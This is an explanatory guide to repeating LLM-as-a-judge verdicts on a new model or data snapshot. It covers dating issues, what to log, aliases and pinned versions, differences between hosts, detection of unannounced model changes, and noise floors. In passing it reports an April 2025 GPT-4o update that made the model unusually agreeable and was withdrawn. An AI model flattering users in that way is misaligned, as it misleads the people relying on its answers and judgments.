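# Replicating an AI-assisted judgment on a different model or as-of date

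## Terms and labels for repeating an automated judgment

An automated judgment is one verdict or score that a software pipeline gives one case under a stated criterion. The case can be an essay, a loan application, a piece of code or a pair of chatbot answers, and the result can be a number, a category, a pass or fail, or a forecast. When a large language model (LLM) does the judging, researchers call it "LLM-as-a-judge". People repeat such judgments because the provider retires the old model, the data go out of date, or somebody doubts the first answer. Some repeated judgments differ from the originals. A case where this happens is a divergence, and divergences look alike whatever caused them.

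Suppose a research group collects the published data-protection policies of 400 organisations and asks whether each policy commits the organisation to telling affected customers about a data breach within 72 hours. The only permitted verdicts are "meets" and "does not meet". Model A judges the policies as of 1 March 2026, using copies the group saved that day. Six months later, the group saves fresh copies and has model B judge the policies as of 1 September 2026. Model A's training data end before 1 March 2026, and model B's end after that date. The two verdicts differ for some organisations. Those organisations may have rewritten their policies between the two dates, model A may have misread the policies in March, or model B may have misread them in September. The verdicts alone are not enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

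### What a judgment consists of

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) describes a pipeline in which the reported score depends on the model, the slice of data, the prompt, the settings for generating text, the parser and any rule for combining several votes. For the 400 policies, the case is one organisation, the criterion is the 72-hour commitment, and the data are the policy text given to the model. The prompt states the criterion. The settings include the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of each word is. The parser is the code that turns the model's written answer into "meets" or "does not meet".

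Strictly, the judge is the model together with its prompt and settings. A group that keeps the model but rewords the prompt therefore has a new judge, and should expect some divergences from the rewording alone.

Parsers deserve more attention than they get. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues had two models debate which of two answers was better, with up to three rounds of rebuttal. If the parser could not read a verdict in the first round, it recorded "A". If it could not read a later one, it kept the previous verdict. When a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, debated the much stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 31.7 percentage points between the first round and the final decision. Yang and colleagues did not attribute this gain to the debate, because the software had stored neither the raw answers nor a record of which ones it had failed to read. They therefore could not tell how much of the gain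 came from the arguments and how much from the fallback rule.

### Four ways to run a judgment again

An exact re-run uses the same model, prompt, settings, parser and data snapshot, which is a frozen copy of the inputs as they stood on a given date. The noise floor is the rate at which judgments still differ between runs when nobody has deliberately changed anything. A re-run on a new model keeps the same snapshot, and a re-run on a new snapshot keeps the same model. A re-run can also change both, as the group with the 400 policies did.

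| Repeat | Model | Data snapshot | One published name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact re-run | same | same | replicability |
| Re-run on a new model | new | same | robustness |
| Re-run on a new snapshot | same | new | reproducibility |
| Change of both | new | new | none |

The names in the last column come from Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, who define each term by what the researcher holds constant. They warn that some disciplines swap two of the terms. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body in computing, exchanged its own definitions of "reproducibility" and "replication" on the advice of a standards organisation, according to its *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020). Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial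 LLM Performance*, found that neither ACM definition fitted their work because the commercial models had changed since the original studies, so they used the two words interchangeably. It is safer to state what changed and what stayed the same than to rely on a label.

Changing the model and the as-of date together is the most natural choice when a new quarter brings new data and a new model, but the results are the hardest to interpret. The group can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the date using its 800 verdicts alone. It needs a crossed re-run, in which each model judges each snapshot.

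Exact re-runs are often impossible, so "exact" in practice means as exact as the provider allows. The essay-scoring study *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) lost one of its twelve judges halfway, when the provider classed the model as "legacy" between the Portuguese and the English data collection and the service refused all 12 test essays. The study also notes that some model names are aliases, which the vendor can redirect to another version. *JudgeArena* (2026), a software framework for LLM judging, logs versions, arguments and dataset hashes and fixes the random seeds, but its developers say they cannot control small non-deterministic effects in the graphics processors or changes over time in how hosted models behave. OpenAI promises that a "pinned" model version stays stable, but Angermeir and colleagues note that nobody has clearly shown how far this holds in practice. They identified 18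 software-engineering studies that looked fit to repeat, but only five were complete enough to run, and they could not fully reproduce any of the five.

### The four dates

Four dates bear on a judgment, and in routine work they are so close together that people stop distinguishing them. The as-of date is the date for which the judgment is made, and the judgment should rest on the information available then. The snapshot date is the day the inputs were frozen. The run date is the day the model produced the verdict. The training cutoff is the end date of the model's training data, as documented by its developer.

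Suppose an auditor asks, on 5 October 2026, whether a certain bank's policy met the 72-hour criterion on 1 March 2026. The nearest archived copy of the policy dates from 26 February. The auditor uses GPT-6 Astra, whose knowledge cutoff the model page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives as 30 April 2026. Now all four dates differ:

- as-of date: 1 March 2026
- snapshot date: 26 February 2026
- run date: 5 October 2026
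- training cutoff: 30 April 2026

Each gap can make the answer wrong. If the bank rewrote its policy on 27 February, the judge reads the wrong text. If a newspaper reported in April that the bank had dropped the 72-hour promise, the report may be in the training data, and the model may answer from it even though the archived policy contains no later information. The run date also matters, most obviously when the judge can search the web. Later information can also enter through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider places before the user's text. On his weblog, Willison quotes a system prompt for Claude Opus 5 that describes events after the model's training cutoff.

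The training cutoff is the most ambiguous of the four, because developers publish more than one date under similar names. Anthropic distinguishes a "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive, from a "training data cutoff", the latest date its training data cover. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first is January 2025 and the second is July 2025. The article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists a knowledge cutoff of May 2026 for Claude Opus 5, while Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives July 2026 as the latest month in which the company collected some of that model's data. Someone who wanted a judgment as of 1 June 2026 would accept Opus 5 based on the May date but reject it based on the July date. The later date is the one to use for this purpose, because a single document from after the as-of date can be enough to make a model get a case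 wrong, or get it right for a bad reason.

### Defect, timing artefact, unmeasured

Every divergence starts out as unmeasured, and it keeps that label until somebody produces evidence for one of the other two.

A defect is an error that evidence from outside the judge has shown. It can sit in four places, and the 400 policies could supply an example of each:

- The original judgment: model A overlooked an annex that contains the 72-hour promise.
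- The new judgment: model B found "72 hours" in a clause about notifying the regulator, and took it for a promise to customers.
- The pipeline: the parser recorded "does not meet" whenever the model returned an empty answer.
- The reference answer, the human label that the group treats as correct: the annotator skipped the annex.

People tend to forget that the reference answer can be wrong. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera cite a 2021 audit by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller of ten widely used benchmark test sets, in which on average at least 3.3 percent of the labels were wrong. At that rate, human labels for the 400 policies would contain about 13 errors, which could be a sizeable share of the divergences the group is trying to explain.

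Evidence from outside the judge includes the policy text, when people read it against the criterion, and a log of raw output that the parser mishandled. It does not include a second model's disagreement or a rationale, the text in which a judge explains its verdict. If model B writes that model A missed the annex, that claim helps the group know where to look, but the evidence is the annex itself, once somebody has opened the document and found the sentence. The annex is then evidence that the first verdict was wrong. Neither the annex nor the rationale establishes why model A went wrong or why model B answered differently.

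A timing artefact is a divergence shown to come from changed data or from knowledge dating from after the as-of date. The evidence has to connect the change to the verdict. For example, an organisation deleted the 72-hour sentence in June, and the same model, under the same prompt, returns "meets" on the March text and "does not meet" on the September text more consistently than the noise floor would explain. Different file dates or an edit between the two copies are not enough, because the organisation may have changed only the postal address in its footer.

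Leakage also counts as timing. It occurs when information from after the as-of date reaches the judgment through the inputs or the model's training. Suppose the group has model B judge the March copies, and B returns "meets" for one organisation because its training data include an April announcement of a new 72-hour promise. The label for this result is "timing artefact". The result is invalid as a judgment for 1 March, and the group has to discard it even if a careful reading of the March text would also have led to "meets".

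A change of model is not in itself a timing artefact, although it happens over time and Angermeir and colleagues list model updates, along with outdated information, among the time-related influences on LLM performance. If A and B read the same snapshot, each gives the same verdict on every run, and the two verdicts differ, then the change of model produced the divergence. This does not show which verdict is correct, and the case stays unmeasured until somebody checks the policy against the criterion.

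The label "unmeasured" is always given with a reason. One reason is that the verdict is unstable. If model B returns "meets" in six runs out of ten, for example, there is no settled second verdict to compare with the first. Another is that nobody has run the test that would decide the matter, such as model A on the September text. A third is that there is no agreed answer. Careful people will disagree about a policy that reads "we aim to inform customers within 72 hours", because the criterion does not specify whether an aim is a commitment. Giving the reason shows what work is needed: more runs, the missing run, or a sharper criterion. The label does not mean that the divergence is harmless, since some unmeasured cases will be defects that nobody has yet looked for.

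The three labels are a working convention, and published studies use other categories. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, ask whether the scores shifted as a whole, whether the cases changed order, or whether the scale stopped distinguishing between cases. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) separates instability within one judge, disagreement across judges, and unanimous contradiction of a published claim.

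### Why neither verdict is right by default

The evidence does not support assuming that the newer model is better and that every divergence from the original verdict is therefore a correction. It also does not support taking the original verdict as the baseline and counting every divergence as the new model's error. The divergences therefore still need to be sorted.

Zhang and Yang had older and newer versions of three open-weight model families score machine-learning research proposals that human reviewers had also assessed. The older Qwen judge scored sound proposals too low, and the older Gemma judge scored flawed ones too high. The older Mistral judge worked, but the newer version, Mistral-Small 3.2, gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score while writing a separate, sensible-looking justification for each. Yang and colleagues compared successive releases of the MiniMax model on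 four datasets and found no statistically significant gain in accuracy from any release to the next.

Agreement between judges is also limited evidence that a verdict is correct. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) checked LLM judges against human preferences between pairs of systems. Two judges from different providers each matched the human conclusion on 22 of 23 comparisons, and both were wrong on the same one. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera point out that a perfectly stable measure can be systematically biased, so a verdict that never changes can still be wrong.

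For the 400 policies, the group should therefore record both verdicts side by side and call neither correct until it has better evidence than the models' judgments. A and B may also both be wrong on some of the policies where they agree, and comparing the two runs cannot find those errors.

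## Recording a judgment so that it can be run again

A spreadsheet that lists 400 organisations and a verdict for each is enough to find the divergences, but not to sort them by cause. To learn whether model A misread a policy in March or never received the annex, the group must know exactly what its software sent to the model and what came back. It can rarely reconstruct either six months later, so it has to save both while the judgments are running. It has to do this for every call, because the model, the host or the input can change halfway through a batch.

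### What to store for each judgment

| Item | What to store | Possible cause of a divergence that it helps to check |
|---|---|---|
| Requested model | the exact name in the request | the two runs asked for different models |
| Returned model | the name in the response, with any code for the backend | the provider answered with another version |
| Hosting provider | the company whose machines ran the model | another host used other software or a compressed copy |
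| System prompt | the full text, or a note that the provider hides it | the standing instructions changed |
| Rendered input | the complete text after the software filled in the template | the judge read a truncated or wrong document |
| Settings | temperature, seed, output limit, reasoning effort | the judge had more randomness or less room to reason |
| Tool results | each query and the full text of each page retrieved | a web page changed, or contained later information |
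| Raw output | the whole response and the reason it stopped | the answer broke off before the verdict |
| Parser | its version, its status for this case, any fallback rule it applied | the verdict came from the software |
| Time of run | start and end, with the time zone | an outage or an announced update fell within the run |

The group can rule out the cause listed beside any item that is identical in both runs, then test the causes beside the items that differ.

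The rendered input is easy to overlook because people assume it is the same as the template plus the policy file. Suppose a bank's policy runs to 90 pages and the software drops everything after page 60 to fit the model's input limit. The template and the file both look correct, and only the text sent to the model shows that the last 30 pages were missing. When Angermeir and colleagues screened software-engineering articles for studies they could repeat, they noted how each one dealt with input limits, along with its prompts, temperature and detailed model version. More than two-thirds of the articles were ruled out earlier because they either pointed to no research materials or had materials too incomplete to retrieve.

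The system prompt is a problem mainly for people who judge cases in a provider's chat product, where the provider writes it and can change it overnight. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) recounts three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X got a version of Grok with a modified system prompt. The company blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. A group that calls the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to the model directly, can usually set and save its own system prompt.

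The record should include the value of every setting, even those left at the default, because providers can change their defaults. It should include the text of each retrieved page, not just a link, because the page may change. It should also include the model's raw output, even when the parser seems to work, as the debate experiment by Yang and colleagues showed.

### Aliases and dated versions

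Providers offer many models under two kinds of name. An alias such as "gpt-4o" points to whichever version the provider currently prefers. A dated name such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" is supposed to mean one version for good, and using it is called pinning. (Providers call dated versions snapshots too, but they have nothing to do with data snapshots.)

A model alias can refer to different versions over time. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable and that OpenAI withdrew within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so anyone who used it as a judge that week and saved only the name could not have told which version gave which verdict.

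Pinning removes this risk as far as the provider keeps its promise of stability, but the pinned name doesn't cover everything that can affect a response. A hosted model consists of its trained weights, the software and hardware that run them, the safety filters and the rules that route requests to machines. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the number of requests processed together, the number of graphics processors and their version can each change the responses. In reasoning models, a tiny rounding difference in an early word can change the rest of the reasoning.

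To measure how much the serving system varies behind a fixed model name, Ristea and Mavroudis collected "system fingerprints", codes returned by OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface. OpenAI's documentation describes the code as identifying the backend configuration that served the request. From 11 March to 10 May 2026, they sent the same prompt to six model names from one account, with temperature 0 and a fixed seed, and collected 69,600 codes. Each dated version would have returned a single code if its name stood for one fixed configuration. The steadiest of them, the GPT-4o version of May 2024, returned 37 different codes, and the pinned version of GPT-4.1 returned 163. No code accounted for more than 18.8 percent of the responses under any name.

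The codes distinguish some versions. The alias "gpt-4o" shared 121 codes with the August 2024 version, 94 percent of that version's set, which fits OpenAI's statement that the alias pointed to that version. The May and November 2024 versions shared no codes with any other name. So the code can help identify a version, but it can't prove that two runs used the same system.

A new code does not prove that the verdicts changed. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the code stands for, and a provider may swap machines without visibly affecting the answers. The group should store the code whenever a provider supplies one, though such codes are becoming rarer. OpenAI has marked the field as deprecated, and its newer Responses interface does not return it.

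### The host matters as well as the model

If the group uses an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to run, it can name the exact weights, and nobody can withdraw them. But most people still rent the computing power from a hosting company, and the same model can perform differently on different hosts. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) discusses a comparison in which the firm Artificial Analysis gave one open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, the same mathematics competition 32 times on each of several hosts. The scores differed noticeably between hosts, even though the reasoning effort was the same.

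A routing service takes requests through one interface and passes each to one of several hosts, often the cheapest or the least busy, so a batch of 400 policies may go to half a dozen companies without the group noticing. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, tested how this affects a routine classification task. They took sentences from British party manifestos and had eight open-weight models classify each one for ideology 100 times through the routing service OpenRouter, which drew on 33 hosts. For comparison, they ran five model configurations on their own hardware. Altogether they collected about a million classifications.

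Models run on the researchers' own hardware at temperature 0 gave the same label on every repetition. Through the routing service, the share of sentences that received the same label all 100 times ranged from 26 percent for the least stable model to 92 percent for the most stable. The low figure is less bad than it sounds, because a single stray label in 100 disqualifies a sentence. If each call had a 1 percent chance of returning a stray label, only about 37 percent of sentences would receive the same label all 100 times. Still, a group that judges each policy once cannot tell which of its verdicts are strays.

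Telling the routing service to use only one host is worth doing, but for five of the eight models it would have removed less than half of the variance, because most of it arose within hosts rather than between them. Higton and colleagues recommend reporting the raw responses and the fullest metadata available. If people may dispute a judgment years later, it is better to run an open-weight model on hardware the group controls, provided the model is good enough for the task. The group then has to keep the weights, the software versions and a description of the hardware.

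### Detecting a change nobody announced

Neither the name nor the provider's metadata shows whether the judge is still the same, so the group has to test it. The simplest way is to have every version of the judge score a fixed set of reference cases. For the 400 policies, 40 cases might be enough, 20 with obvious answers and 20 borderline. The group runs each case several times before the batch, after it, and again before any re-run. Large changes show up immediately. This kind of test revealed the withdrawn model in the essay-scoring study mentioned earlier.

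Smaller changes are harder to see, because most verdicts stay the same when a model changes slightly. Earlier work got around this by running many queries. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks in 2023, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that this approach takes thousands of queries. The versions were also already known to be different.

Their own test looks underneath the answer. Before a model writes a word or part of a word (a token), it computes a probability for every token it could write. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest of these. The test sends the single letter "x", asks for one token of output, and repeats this to get a first sample of log probabilities. Later it collects a second sample of the same size. For each token *i*, it takes the average log probability in each sample, and then averages the absolute differences over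 all *n* tokens:

S = (1/n) × Σ |average₁(i) − average₂(i)|

Log probabilities fluctuate a little even when nothing changes, so S is never exactly zero. To judge whether S is too large, the test pools the two samples, splits them at random into two new groups many times, and computes S for each split. If only 1 percent of the random splits give a value as large as the original, chance is a poor explanation. On deliberately altered copies of five open-weight models, the test could detect a single step of fine-tuning, which is about the smallest change a developer can make by training. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks for a year would cost 14 cents.

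Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 real endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve a model) at ten providers for more than four months, using S with a deliberately high threshold instead of the random deals. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. No provider confirmed any of the changes. Two of the providers they asked did not reply, and two others declined to give details. At least one of the 37 was probably cosmetic, since the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed.

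They found no change on any of the 19 OpenAI endpoints. One was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which they watched from June to December 2025. In Ristea and Mavroudis's survey the following spring, the same pinned version returned 129 different fingerprint codes. The two periods do not overlap, and the high threshold could have missed small changes. Even so, the backend most likely rotates constantly while the model's answers stay much the same on average. A change in output probabilities is therefore better evidence that the judge has changed than a new fingerprint code is.

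The main limitation is that only 23 percent of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter returned log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, designed a test that needs only the model's answers. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. At temperature 0 a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these "border inputs" it can give either one, and even a small change to the model tends to break the tie. To find border inputs, the test sends short random prompts three times each and keeps those that produced more than one answer. It then samples these prompts 50 times as a baseline. Each later check needs only three samples from each of five prompts.

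Over 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, this test flagged eight lasting changes. One is independently confirmed in the public changelog of the host Together AI, which on 29 January redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Requests using the old name would still have returned answers, so a re-run in February would have looked like an exact repeat.

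Neither test can distinguish a new model from new server software. An alarm on the letter "x" is a reason to run the reference cases again, but it does not show that any verdict about a privacy policy has changed. The idea behind border inputs also suggests including borderline policies in those cases, since a slight change is more likely to alter their verdicts. The group has to collect the baseline at the time of the original run, because a baseline collected later would miss any change that had already happened.

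Ristea and Mavroudis also discuss a stronger method, in which the provider would run the model inside sealed hardware that signs each answer with a key tied to the exact weights and configuration. Any later user could then verify which system had answered. The two note that the key management this requires does not yet exist for AI systems.

### Keeping failed runs apart from disagreements

Some of what looks like disagreement between two runs is just things going wrong. The group should keep a log that lists every attempt and assigns it a status before anybody compares verdicts. Suppose model B's run on the 400 policies produced this:

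- 379 valid runs
- 11 runs with last month's wording of the criterion
- 6 calls that timed out or that the model refused
- 4 answers that the parser could not read

Only the 379 valid runs can count towards the rate of divergence. A timeout gives no second verdict to compare with the first, and a run with the wrong prompt gives a verdict from a different judge. If the group left all 21 faulty runs in the comparison and the parser's fallback was "does not meet", it could report a few divergences unrelated to how model B reads policies. An unreadable answer that the software turned into a verdict may also prove a defect in the pipeline, so the log should point to the raw output.

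The group then repeats the 21 runs and keeps the failed attempts in the log next to the new ones. The decision to repeat a run has to depend on its status, never on its verdict. If someone repeats only the runs where B surprisingly disagreed with A, the two models will appear more alike than they are. Nobody will be able to detect this later if the new attempts have overwritten the old ones.

### When the model, the data or the raw output is gone

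If the provider has retired model A, the group can't rerun the March judgments on it. The group also can't find out how stable A's verdicts were unless it saved repeat runs at the time. It can still have model B judge the March copies, so that changes in the data don't affect the comparison, and people can still check a disputed verdict against the March copy.

A group that expects model A to be retired can do better by choosing a backup. While A is still available, the group runs an open-weight model on the same 400 policies, compares its verdicts with A's and with human labels, and saves the weights. The backup will still run years later, but it is a different judge. If it disagreed with A on 20 policies in March, it can't replace A on those 20.

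Losing the data is usually worse, because a crossed re-run is impossible without the March copies. A public web archive may have a copy from a nearby date. If archived copies from before and after 1 March contain the same sentence about customers and 72 hours, the sentence was very probably there on 1 March too. The group can be far more certain if it stored a hash of each file. A hash is a short string computed from the file's contents, and it changes with any edit, so a recovered copy with the same hash is the same file. A hash takes almost no space, and a group can usually keep it even if it must delete the document for copyright or confidentiality reasons.

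When only the raw output is missing, the group can't tell from the spreadsheet whether the model gave the stored verdict or the parser introduced it. If model A is still available, the group can send it the saved input ten more times. If A answers "meets" every time where the spreadsheet has "does not meet", the group can reasonably suspect a parser fault, but A may also have changed since March, so the case stays unmeasured. If the model, the data and the raw output are all gone, the group can only make a new judgment, which it should publish as such rather than as a replication.

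## How often a judgment differs from itself

If model A and the March copies are still available, the group can send model A the same 400 policies again with the same prompt and settings. Some verdicts will probably change. The share that changes is model A's noise floor, which the group needs to know before interpreting any difference between model A and model B. If each model's verdicts change on 5 percent of the policies when it is rerun, then 20 divergences between the two models are no more than chance would produce.

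### Why identical calls give different verdicts

At a temperature above zero, the software picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. If the model gives "meets" a probability of 70 percent and "does not meet" 30 percent, about three calls in ten will return "does not meet". When the model reasons before giving a verdict, the software makes hundreds of these picks, and an early one can lead the reasoning to a different conclusion.

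Even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token, answers can differ because the probabilities vary slightly from call to call. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how many other requests the provider is processing. Many large models also pass each token through only a few of their internal sub-networks, called experts, and other requests being processed at the same time can affect which ones. Providers also spread requests over different generations of hardware. These effects are tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. *Pinned and Still Unstable* lists all three as likely causes of the variation it measured, but does not establish which of them was responsible, because an outside user sees only the answers.

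Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, tested aisev, an open-source safety evaluation from Japan's AI Safety Institute in which a language model grades each answer as a pass or a fail. The code did not set a temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1.0, and over 20 identical runs the verdicts on some borderline items disagreed up to about half the time. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the disagreement but did not eliminate it. Across 690 calls to models from two providers, one or two of seven borderline items still changed verdict, even when the software could pick only the most probable token.

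Temperature 0 is also becoming harder to get. Tamba notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer have a temperature setting. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran GPT-5.6 Luna at 1.0 because the vendor fixes its temperature at that value, and ran their other LLM judges at 0.

When temperature 0 does make a model's answers repeatable, it hides the model's uncertainty without removing it, as Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. A model that gives "meets" a probability of 51 percent will return "meets" on every call, just like a model that gives it 100 percent. In the essay-scoring study *LLM Judges as Raters*, the researchers' choice of sampling temperature accounted for between 38 and 100 percent of the variation between repeat scores, depending on the judge.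 In an experiment in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The typical standard deviation of the five scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.

A verdict can be steadier without being more accurate. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open-weight models check whether summaries were consistent with their source articles, and compared the verdicts with human labels. With random sampling switched off, Llama 3.1 scored 58.4 percent on an accuracy measure that gives both labels equal weight. With sampling on, its single runs averaged 59.1 percent, and a majority vote over three runs scored 61.4 percent. The order was the same for the other two models. Temperature 0 is still a sensible default for the 400 policies because it makes re-runs easier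 to compare, but unanimous verdicts at temperature 0 don't show that the policy was clear-cut for the model.

### From a single case to the noise floor

Let *p* be the probability that a judge returns "meets" for one particular policy. Two runs disagree if the first returns "meets" and the second does not, or the other way round. Each of these has the probability p(1 − p), so

probability that two identical runs disagree = 2p(1 − p)

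At p = 0.9, the chance that two runs disagree is 18 percent. This is nearly twice the 10 percent chance that a given run returns the rarer verdict, because either run can be the one that returns it. The chance of disagreement is highest at p = 0.5, where it reaches 50 percent. If the judge can also return a tie, the maximum rises to two-thirds.

The noise floor of a batch is the average of these probabilities over all its cases, and it can be far from the probability for any one case. If 340 of the 400 policies always get the same verdict and the other 60 have p = 0.8, two runs will disagree on about 19 policies, so the noise floor is about 5 percent. But the chance of a disagreement is zero for each of the 340 policies and 32 percent for each of the other 60.

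*Pinned and Still Unstable* began with a pilot in which Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 50 prompts ten times each at temperature 0. Two runs disagreed 6.4 percent of the time on average. The full study used four judges, and each made every judgment ten times. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user requests, each judge compared the answers of ten models with those of a fixed baseline model, for a total of 5,000 comparisons per judge. Two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on 4.9 percent of them. It gave the same verdict all ten times on 87.5 percent of the comparisons, and on the rest two runs disagreed about 40 percent of the time.

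Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13 percent of its Arena-Hard verdicts from one run to another, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 9.7 percent of its verdicts on a second benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. Caching may explain some of that gap. If the provider stores answers and returns the stored copy when a request is repeated, the judge looks more consistent than it is, and the study did nothing to prevent this. Occasional caching would make all the study's rates too low, and possibly Haiku's more than the others.

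Studies also define their rates differently. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models choose between two answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks, at temperature 1. The paper's "flip rate" is the share of runs that did not return the most common verdict. It averaged 13.6 percent, but the median was only 4 percent for one judge and 6 percent for the other, so a minority of very unstable tasks pulled the average up. One task reached 56 percent, which is possible only because the judge could also call a tie. Yagubyan reads the average as one evaluation in seven changing on a re-run, which is a little low because either run can return the less common verdict. An average flip rate of 13.6 percent means that two runs disagree between 14 and 24 percent of the time. However, Yagubyan picked answers of similar quality and shuffled their order between runs, so the figure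 includes the judges' sensitivity to order and would probably be lower for an ordinary mix of cases.

### Why a steady average can hide unsteady verdicts

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, used the 500 requests from a later version of Arena-Hard, with one fixed answer to each from GPT-4.1 mini and one from o3-mini. A pinned version of GPT-4.1 judged every pair at temperature 0, once in each order, on a five-step scale with "significantly better" for either answer at the ends. Yorke averaged the two verdicts and recorded a win, a tie or a loss for GPT-4.1 mini. Its overall scores in three unchanged runs on the same day were close, at 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but an average of 21.2 percent of the individual outcomes changed between any two runs.

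The overall score barely moved because the changes cancelled out. Between the first two runs 105 outcomes changed, 56 of them in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favour of o3-mini. Most were small steps into or out of a tie, and only 2 percent of outcomes went from a win to a loss or the reverse. They were also concentrated where the judge had little preference to begin with. Yorke measured the strength of the preference, from 0 for a tie to 2 for the strongest verdict in both orders, and counted how often the outcome changed between two other runs:

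| Strength of preference | Outcomes that changed on an unchanged re-run |
|---|---|
| 0 | 43.4% |
| 0.5 | 33.8% |
| 1 | 17.6% |
| 1.5 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 5.5% |

In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) found a similar cancellation in a different kind of test. Fourteen models answered the same 294 questions twice, at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, and software scored each answer as right or wrong. Of the 4,116 scores, 221 (5.4 percent) changed, 115 from right to wrong and 106 from wrong to right.

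Suppose model A finds in both of its runs that 310 of the 400 policies meet the criterion. The two runs could still disagree on 20 policies, ten in each direction. The total would be good enough for a report on how common the 72-hour promise is, but not for a letter telling a particular bank that its policy falls short.

Even rankings based on total scores can change between runs when models are close. Yorke scored the three runs by Arena-Hard's own method against published results for 27 other models, and GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, the noisiest judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its top three models on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of all pairs of runs, although no model went from beating the baseline to losing to it.

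Yorke's 21 percent is far above the 5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for several plausible reasons. Yorke chose two models whose published comparison was nearly even, so many pairs were close calls. Each outcome also combined two judgments, either of which could change. The required form of the answer may matter most, since only 2 to 7 percent of outcomes changed on a re-run when Yorke's judge returned just a label, without reasoning first. None of these rates can therefore be used as the noise floor for another task, so the group has to measure its own for each model and each prompt it uses.

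### How many repeats are enough

A judge that gives the same verdict five times in a row looks settled. To see how much this proves, let *q* be the probability that a run returns the other verdict. The chance of *r* unanimous runs is then (1 − q)^r. Values of q for which this chance is below 5 percent are hard to reconcile with the result, which gives a 95 percent upper bound:

q < 1 − 0.05^(1/r)

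| Unanimous runs | Upper bound on the rate of the other verdict | How often two runs could still disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 50% |
| 10 | 26% | 38% |
| 20 | 14% | 24% |
| 50 | 6% | 11% |

Five unanimous runs are barely enough to rule out a judge that decides by coin toss. *Pinned and Still Unstable* gives about the same range for five runs, but still recommends five as the minimum for a published leaderboard, as a compromise with the cost of further runs. The bound is pessimistic for a case picked at random, since most cases are stable, but it is appropriate for a disputed case, because nobody can assume that its verdict is one of the stable ones.

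The group can estimate each model's noise floor for the batch with only two runs of all 400 policies. If model A's two runs differ on 24 policies, its noise floor is 6 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 4 to 9 percent. But two runs give almost no information about any single policy. For the policies on which A and B diverge, the group should run each model at least ten more times, or 20 if much depends on the answer. It should fix the number in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks convincing makes the verdicts appear more settled than they are.

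A majority vote is a good way to remove stray verdicts. In Yagubyan's data, it took an average of 11 runs for the majority to have a 95 percent chance of matching the majority of all 50 runs, and the most unstable tasks needed 15. A vote helps much less in a borderline case. If a judge returns "meets" with a probability of 0.6, the majority of 11 runs will be "does not meet" about a quarter of the time. The group should store the split as well as the winner, because a vote of six to five shows much less agreement than a vote of eleven to none.

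This arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent, so the group should turn off caching where the provider allows it. Adding a meaningless random string to each prompt also avoids the cache, but it changes the input slightly and may cause some of the measured variation. Runs made within a few minutes may all reach the same machines and agree too closely, while runs spread over several weeks may include an unannounced update. Spreading them over a few days, with the reference cases at the start and the end, is a reasonable compromise.

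### Comparing a divergence rate with the noise floor

Each model has its own noise floor, and a comparison of two models has to take both into account. Yorke's method is to subtract the average of the two noise floors from the rate of divergence:

excess = divergence between A and B − ½ × (noise floor of A + noise floor of B)

The algebra for a single policy shows why this works. If A returns "meets" with probability p and B with probability q, they disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the rates at which each disagrees with itself, 2p(1 − p) and 2q(1 − q), leaves (p − q)². This excess is zero when p = q, even if both judges often disagree with themselves, and 1 when one judge always returns "meets" and the other never does.

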